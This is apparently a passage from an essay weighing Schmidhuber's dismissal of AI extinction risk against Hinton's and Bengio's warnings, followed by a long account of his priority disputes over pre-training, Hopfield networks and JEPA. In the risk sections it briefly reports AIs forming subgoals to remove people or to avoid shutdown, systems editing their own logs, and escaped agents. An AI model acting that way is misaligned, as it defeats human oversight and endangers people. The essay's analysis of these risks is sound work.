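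The comparison with ants has the same weakness. People rarely hate ants, but they pour concrete over nests to build car parks. Schmidhuber partly concedes this in The Hindu, saying that humans are responsible for the "accidental extermination" of many species. He treats this as less serious than the wars between humans and machines in films, but accidental extermination still causes extinction. His other example, frogs, also weakens his argument, because amphibians are the most threatened class of vertebrates.

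Hinton uses a different animal, saying in the podcast *Godfather of AI* that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken". There are billions of chickens, so a species can be very numerous and still have no say over how it lives. His more serious reply is that even without a malicious human, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as Ma reports him warning in September 2026. For example, an AI with no interest in people would still have a reason to deal with them if they could switch it off.

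Schmidhuber told The Hindu that one should be afraid of someone "when you share goals and have to fight for it." An AI whose goal is to keep running has this kind of conflict with people who want to be able to stop it.

His second safeguard is curiosity. AIs will be very interested in humans as the origin of their civilization and will want to protect life, according to the description of *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), an interview MLST had filmed earlier. But an AI driven by artificial curiosity, as he designed it, would lose interest in people once it understood them. He told The Hindu as much, saying that the AIs would be "super interested" for as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. Curiosity also doesn't guarantee kindness in the meantime, since scientists are curious about laboratory mice but still experiment on them.

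Schmidhuber also expects many AIs with different goals, competing and cooperating, according to the MLST description. This is a fair objection to stories about a single all-powerful machine, and some of the AIs might restrain others. But it makes his forecast less comforting, because if "almost all" of them leave, as he told Jazzyear, people still have to live with the ones that stay.

Schmidhuber's forecast implies human extinction only if one also assumes that the smarter machines will take control and that losing control will be fatal for people. He could reject either assumption. But existential risk also includes a permanent loss of human control. He told the BBVA audience that, after a near-term future centred on humans, AIs will spread through the visible universe in a way that "humans won't be able to follow". He compared this with the origin of life and called it a privilege to witness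 the beginning. To that extent he expects something close to what Hinton and Bengio fear, and they disagree about whether it would be bad.

### Raising AIs like children

When Jazzyear's interviewer said that some people saw no room for trial and error with general AI, Schmidhuber answered that this was like having no more children because one might become a serial killer. He said that people who educate "babies and AIs" in a friendly, rational and responsible way greatly increase the chance that they will benefit society. In 2017 he had told The Hindu that parents let children explore but punish them when they burn ants with a magnifying glass, and that the children gradually adopt their parents' values. He said children understand those values better as they experience more situations.

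Good training probably does help, as a good upbringing does, but a superintelligent AI could do far more harm than a child who turns out badly. Such a child can kill some people, but millions of others, including the police, are about as clever and strong as he is. Parents accept the small risk of raising a murderer because he would not endanger everyone at once. A superintelligent AI would have no equals among humans, and a developer can copy its weights, along with any faults, onto thousands of machines. Bengio argued in 2025, Fortune reported, that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it mattered.

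In 2017 Schmidhuber also argued that AIs have an advantage over children. When a neural network causes a car crash, he said, engineers can trace which neuron influenced which, whereas people often lie about what they did. He concluded that artificial systems are "in that sense" under control. Engineers can still read every weight in a network. But Piper describes systems that edit their own logs, so an AI can also leave a false record of what it did, and tracing neurons helps only if somebody knows there is something to investigate.

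Schmidhuber has never claimed that a good upbringing guarantees safe AI. In the June 2023 interview he said that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever". He supported alignment research but thought there were limits to how far anyone could control the goals of advanced systems. He had told The Hindu that nobody can prove children will always do the right thing, especially if they are smarter than their parents. In the 2011 Q&A he said that all attempts to ensure there would be only "provably friendly" AIs seemed doomed, because somebody would eventually publish the code for a self-improving AI that users could give their own goals.

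The self-improving system he had in mind shows why a proof would not be enough. His Gödel machine, published in 2003, is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. In simplified form, if $u$ measures how well the machine achieves its goal, it may replace its program $p$ with a new one $p'$ only when it has proved that

$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid p']>\mathbb{E}[u\mid p]$$

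where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. The proof guarantees that each rewrite serves the goal $u$. It does not show that $u$ is good for people, and the user chooses $u$. Today's language models come with no such proof even about their own goals.

These concessions bring him closer to Hinton and Bengio than his tone suggests. All three think that machines smarter than people are coming and that nobody can yet guarantee they will be safe. Schmidhuber has not explained how large a risk he would accept, or why the remaining risk should not worry people more. In November 2024 an audience member asked him whether people could lose control of a self-aware AI. Schmidhuber said he did not "have exactly a reassuring message" but saw little reason to worry. He then explained at length how a machine can be self-aware, and did not return to the question of control.

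He also wants AIs to have more freedom than a cautious parent might give a child. He told the same audience that AIs that cannot set their own goals will never become as smart as those that can. If he is right, the most capable AIs will be the ones whose goals their makers know least about, and companies that want that capability will have a reason to build them. Hinton's warning about subgoals applies even to AIs that pursue only the goals people give them, so it applies with more force to AIs that set their own.

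### Where the three stood in late 2026

Hinton had become more insistent. He addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026, and in October he answered an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton said humans are creating "alien beings". He also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

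In January, Bengio's own research had made him more optimistic, as Goldman reported. On 24 November, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reported his worry that society is not ready for what is coming. The two views are compatible, because a method for building safe AI helps only if the companies racing to build AI use it.

Schmidhuber's latest known remarks about the danger date from November 2024. He is not known to have commented on the pauses, the shelved model or the escaped agents of 2026, so it is unclear whether he would still say that AI poses no new existential threat "currently".

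## The dispute over credit after the warnings, 2023 to 2026

Since the warnings of 2023, Schmidhuber has written far more about credit than about danger. That December he published a technical report accusing the Turing laureates Hinton, Bengio and LeCun of republishing other people's methods and ideas without credit. The report covers more than a dozen priority disputes. In each case Schmidhuber compares the date of an earlier publication, often from his own laboratory, with the date of the laureate's.

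### The charges against Hinton and Bengio

One of Schmidhuber's main charges against Hinton is that he failed to credit earlier work on pre-training. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues trained deep networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data before training them on the actual task. Schmidhuber had pre-trained a stack of recurrent networks in 1991. Each network learned to predict its next input and passed to the next network only what it had failed to predict. He says the 2006 work cited neither this nor Ivakhnenko's layer-by-layer training of 1965. He also claims priority for distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. He published a version in 1991, and Hinton published his in 2015.

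Against Bengio, he repeats his claim about GANs and adds the vanishing-gradient problem. When a recurrent network reads a long sequence, the influence of an early input on the final error is a product of many factors, one for each step. If each factor is about 0.9, then after 100 steps the influence is

$$0.9^{100}\approx 0.00003$$

and the network learns almost nothing from the early input. Hochreiter analysed this in his 1991 thesis, which he wrote in German under Schmidhuber, and Bengio published an analysis with two colleagues in 1994. But Bengio's 2016 textbook with Goodfellow and Aaron Courville says that separate researchers discovered the problem independently, and cites Hochreiter first. On this point at least, Bengio has done what Schmidhuber asks of people who reinvent something.

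Schmidhuber explained his standard of proof in March 2025 in a long post to a machine learning mailing list. He was replying to Bradford (2025), whose *IAIFI Research Panel* invited the list to a discussion of Hinton's Nobel Prize. He wrote that science settles disputes over credit by facts "such as time stamps of publications and patents". He restated his 2015 rule on accidental reinvention, now asking for a published correction and for citations from then on. He also cited Oxford University's guidance that plagiarism can be unintentional.

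Time stamps show who published first, but not whether two methods are the same, which is what people mostly argue about in these cases, or whether the later author knew of the earlier work. The dates therefore can't prove plagiarism. When a university warns students about unintentional plagiarism, it usually means careless use of something they have read, and a researcher who has never seen a German thesis hasn't used it. Schmidhuber can reasonably demand a correction without alleging plagiarism.

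In the 2025 version of his *Annotated History*, Schmidhuber acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest but says he considers it his duty to write this history because he seems to know more about it than others do. He leaves it to future historians to correct any bias. Readers can check his dates independently, but he chose which disputes to list and which resemblances to count.

### The call to revoke the Turing Award

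In July 2024, 田 asked Schmidhuber whether the three laureates owed him an apology. He answered that they had never apologised or corrected their papers, and concluded, "So I guess they should be stripped of their awards."

He cited two ACM rules. Under the association's code of ethics, computing professionals should "credit the creators of ideas, inventions, work, and artifacts". Under the second rule, ACM may revoke an honour if it decides that this is "in the best interests of the field", but it does not have to, even if someone proves that a laureate broke the first rule. A missing citation would also be a weak reason to revoke this award, since ACM gave it for the whole body of work that made deep networks practical.

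In 2025 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared in the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, which *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) mentions alongside the Turing Award.

### Hinton's Nobel Prize

On 8 October 2024 Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) cites their "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The prize recognised two inventions in particular, the Hopfield network and Hinton's Boltzmann machine.

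A Hopfield network stores patterns and recalls a whole pattern from a damaged copy. Each unit $s_i$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The weight between two units records how often they agree across the stored patterns $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^P$, and each unit then keeps adopting the sign of its weighted input:

$$w_{ij}=\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\xi_i^{\mu}\xi_j^{\mu},\qquad s_i\leftarrow \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}s_j\Big)$$

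Hopfield defined an energy for the network, borrowing from the physics of magnets:

$$E=-\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}s_is_j$$

If the units update one at a time, $E$ never rises, so the network has to settle.

Hinton published the Boltzmann machine in 1985 with David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski. It uses the same kind of energy but makes the updates random, so that the network visits a state with a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, where $T$ sets the amount of randomness. It also has hidden units, which the data do not set directly. To train it, one compares how often two units agree when the network sees data with how often they agree when it runs freely:

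$$\Delta w_{ij}\propto \langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{free}}$$

Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a technical report and in his reply to Bradford. His case against Hopfield is good. In 1972 Amari published a network whose weights are correlations of the stored patterns, and which recalls a stored pattern when given a similar one. Hopfield's paper, published ten years later, does not cite this work. Hopfield knew of Amari, because the paper cites his 1977 and 1978 papers on another topic. According to Schmidhuber, Hopfield's 2007 survey of Hopfield networks doesn't cite the 1972 paper either.

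Schmidhuber accepts that Hopfield added an analysis of how many patterns the network can store and the energy argument for units that update in turn. He says that updating in turn hardly differs in practice from Amari's version, where all units update at once. The two can differ in principle, though. Suppose two units are joined by a weight of 1, with one at $+1$ and the other at $-1$. If both update together, they swap signs forever. If one updates first, they agree and stay that way. Hopfield's proof was therefore an advance, but he should still have cited the network it improved.

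The case against Hinton is weaker. Schmidhuber complains that the 1985 paper did not cite Ivakhnenko, or Amari's work of 1967–68 on training deep networks by gradient descent. Ivakhnenko added layers one by one, fitted each by regression, and used separate data to decide which units to remove. The Boltzmann machine is a different method, which learns the probabilities of different patterns from the agreement between its units. All three methods had the same broad aim, to make hidden layers learn something useful, and one can fairly say that Hinton should have cited the earlier two, but leaving them out isn't plagiarism in any ordinary sense.

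Schmidhuber has a stronger case against the history told around the Nobel Prize. Ivakhnenko had trained networks with hidden layers four years before Minsky and Papert's 1969 book showed the limits of networks without them. Schmidhuber quotes Sejnowski as saying that researchers abandoned the field after the book and that a new generation returned to it in the 1980s. He says the Nobel committee repeated this account in its material for the public.

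Fortune (2024) reported Schmidhuber's complaint as a claim that the prize overlooked Amari and Werbos. Werbos matters mainly to the history of backpropagation, and Schmidhuber himself noted that the prize was not for backpropagation. He also conceded that the committee's background document briefly cites Amari and correctly credits Linnainmaa and Werbos. The document was published with the prize, so it was not a reply to his charge, but it shows that the committee had not ignored all the earlier work.

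The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg also objected, writing to a mailing list that both laureates had won for models they did not discover. Sara Solla, a physicist, replied that he had been complaining about credit since the mid-1980s, which he denied. In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, Grossberg (2024) quotes her as also accusing him of ignoring Hopfield's 1982 paper, which had 27,946 citations, and measuring his own priority against Hopfield's 1984 paper instead. The 1982 paper came before one Grossberg published with Michael Cohen in 1983, but after Amari's of 1972. Its citations show Hopfield's influence, which nobody disputes.

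Marcus welcomed that year's chemistry prize for AI much more enthusiastically than Hinton's prize, but he called Hinton original, persistent and a leading figure in the field for decades. Hinton had said in 2020 that he would not discuss credit with Schmidhuber again. In an earlier interview quoted by Analytics India Magazine, Hinton called the press reports about backpropagation a rare case where "an academic feels he has got too much credit for something".

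### LeCun and the JEPA dispute

In March 2026 Schmidhuber turned to LeCun with a technical note titled "Who invented JEPA?". JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, is LeCun's 2022 proposal for how machines could learn about the world. Two encoders, $f$ and $g$, turn related inputs $x$ and $y$, such as neighbouring parts of a video, into lists of numbers called embeddings. A predictor $P$ then learns to guess one embedding from the other by reducing

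$$\lVert P(f(x))-g(y)\rVert^2$$

The system predicts an embedding rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the flutter of leaves. The main difficulty is collapse, in which the encoders give every input the same embedding and the predictions become perfect but useless. Training has to prevent this.

Schmidhuber says JEPA is essentially "predictability maximization", which he and his student Daniel Prelinger published in 1992. Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reposts his explanation. In the simplest version, which closely resembles JEPA, one network compresses its input while a second network, given a related input, learns to predict the compressed form. The first network is trained to make its output predictable while keeping enough information to prevent collapse.

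LeCun joked in reply that he had written $f(x)=0$ in high school, that every theory and algorithm is a special case of it, and that he had therefore invented everything. The joke works against anyone who claims credit only for a more general idea, but less well against the 1992 paper, which describes the specific components that define JEPA.

Czinner (2026), in *The 90-year-old idea behind JEPA models*, gives credit to the statistician Harold Hotelling. In 1936 Hotelling showed how to take two sets of measurements and find the weighted sum of each that correlates best with the other. Czinner notes that Hotelling's method is linear, unlike JEPA, and uses no shared encoder. Schmidhuber could use those differences to defend his priority over Hotelling, but then LeCun could point to differences between the 1992 method and JEPA.

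In June, akmaier raised a broader objection in *Five Months in Munich*, answering an essay by David Ha on Schmidhuber's work. Ha had written that virtually every core building block of modern AI systems appeared within a few months of 1991. Akmaier replied that this should not erase the decades of work that made the ideas succeed at scale. Ha co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which hired Schmidhuber as chief scientific adviser in September. The company's *The Next Frontier* (2026) supports Schmidhuber's version of the history, calling Amari the "true pioneer of Hopfield Networks".

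### Did the quarrel over credit become a quarrel over risk?

The two subjects often came up together. The June 2023 podcast moved from credit to existential risk, and 田 asked about both a year later. But Schmidhuber did not mention the laureates in his answers about safety, or their warnings in his answers about the laureates. His long post to Bradford's thread did not mention the warning Hinton had given in his Nobel banquet speech three months earlier, that people might lose control of machines smarter than themselves. Schmidhuber is not known to have argued that the laureates' record on credit makes their warnings less believable.

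Journalists did more to link the two disputes. Hinton, the "godfather of AI", explained on 1 May 2023 why he had left Google. Six days later, *The Guardian* ran a headline that called Schmidhuber the "father of AI" and reported his view that AI should not be feared. The labels made it seem that whoever had the stronger claim to have invented AI would also know better whether it was dangerous. Schmidhuber has not always encouraged this. When 田 asked whether he liked being called the father of modern AI, he said that it takes "an entire civilization" to build AI.

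People who take the warnings seriously also cite prizes in support. One explainer video on AI risk mentions Hinton and Bengio's Turing Award, which it compares to the Nobel Prize, before describing their fears. By contrast, in an online discussion of Schmidhuber's claims, one commenter suspected an agenda behind the praise for Hinton and doubted that Hinton would get so much attention if he were less worried about AI.

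LeCun's case shows that Schmidhuber does not choose his targets by their views on risk. LeCun rejects the fears about extinction, as Schmidhuber does, yet Schmidhuber named him in the 2023 report, wanted his award revoked too, and singled him out in 2026. If the campaign over credit were a way to discredit the warnings, Schmidhuber would have had good reason to leave LeCun alone. Years of resentment could still have made him quicker to suspect Hinton's or Bengio's motives. Despite the dispute, aadimnepal reports, Schmidhuber, Bengio and LeCun all spoke at a workshop in April 2026. Schmidhuber spoke on the history of world models, Bengio on a way to use them for safety, and LeCun on JEPA.

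The credit record should matter to someone weighing the warnings to the extent that they rely on the judgement of the person giving them. Hinton's guess of a 10% chance of extinction rests largely on his judgement, so his expertise and honesty matter. The dispute gives little reason to doubt his expertise, because he has spent decades building neural networks and would know no more about them today if he had been the first to publish backpropagation. If someone showed that he had knowingly hidden earlier work, people would have reason to doubt his honesty about other things they cannot check, such as why he left Google. But there is little evidence that he did. A missing citation can come from ignorance or carelessness, and Hinton publicly turned down credit for backpropagation when the press offered it.

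The dispute over credit, like his motives for warning, doesn't affect the arguments that other people can check for themselves. For example, publication dates have no bearing on whether his reasoning about subgoals is sound.

The same applies to Schmidhuber. In September 2026, he claimed in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) to have published the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve. Many warnings about superintelligence depend on this process. If his claim is right, he has thought about it for longer than almost anyone, and his opinion deserves a hearing. But being first in 1987 wouldn't mean he knows what a self-improving AI would do to people, and it wouldn't strengthen his argument that such machines will leave for space.
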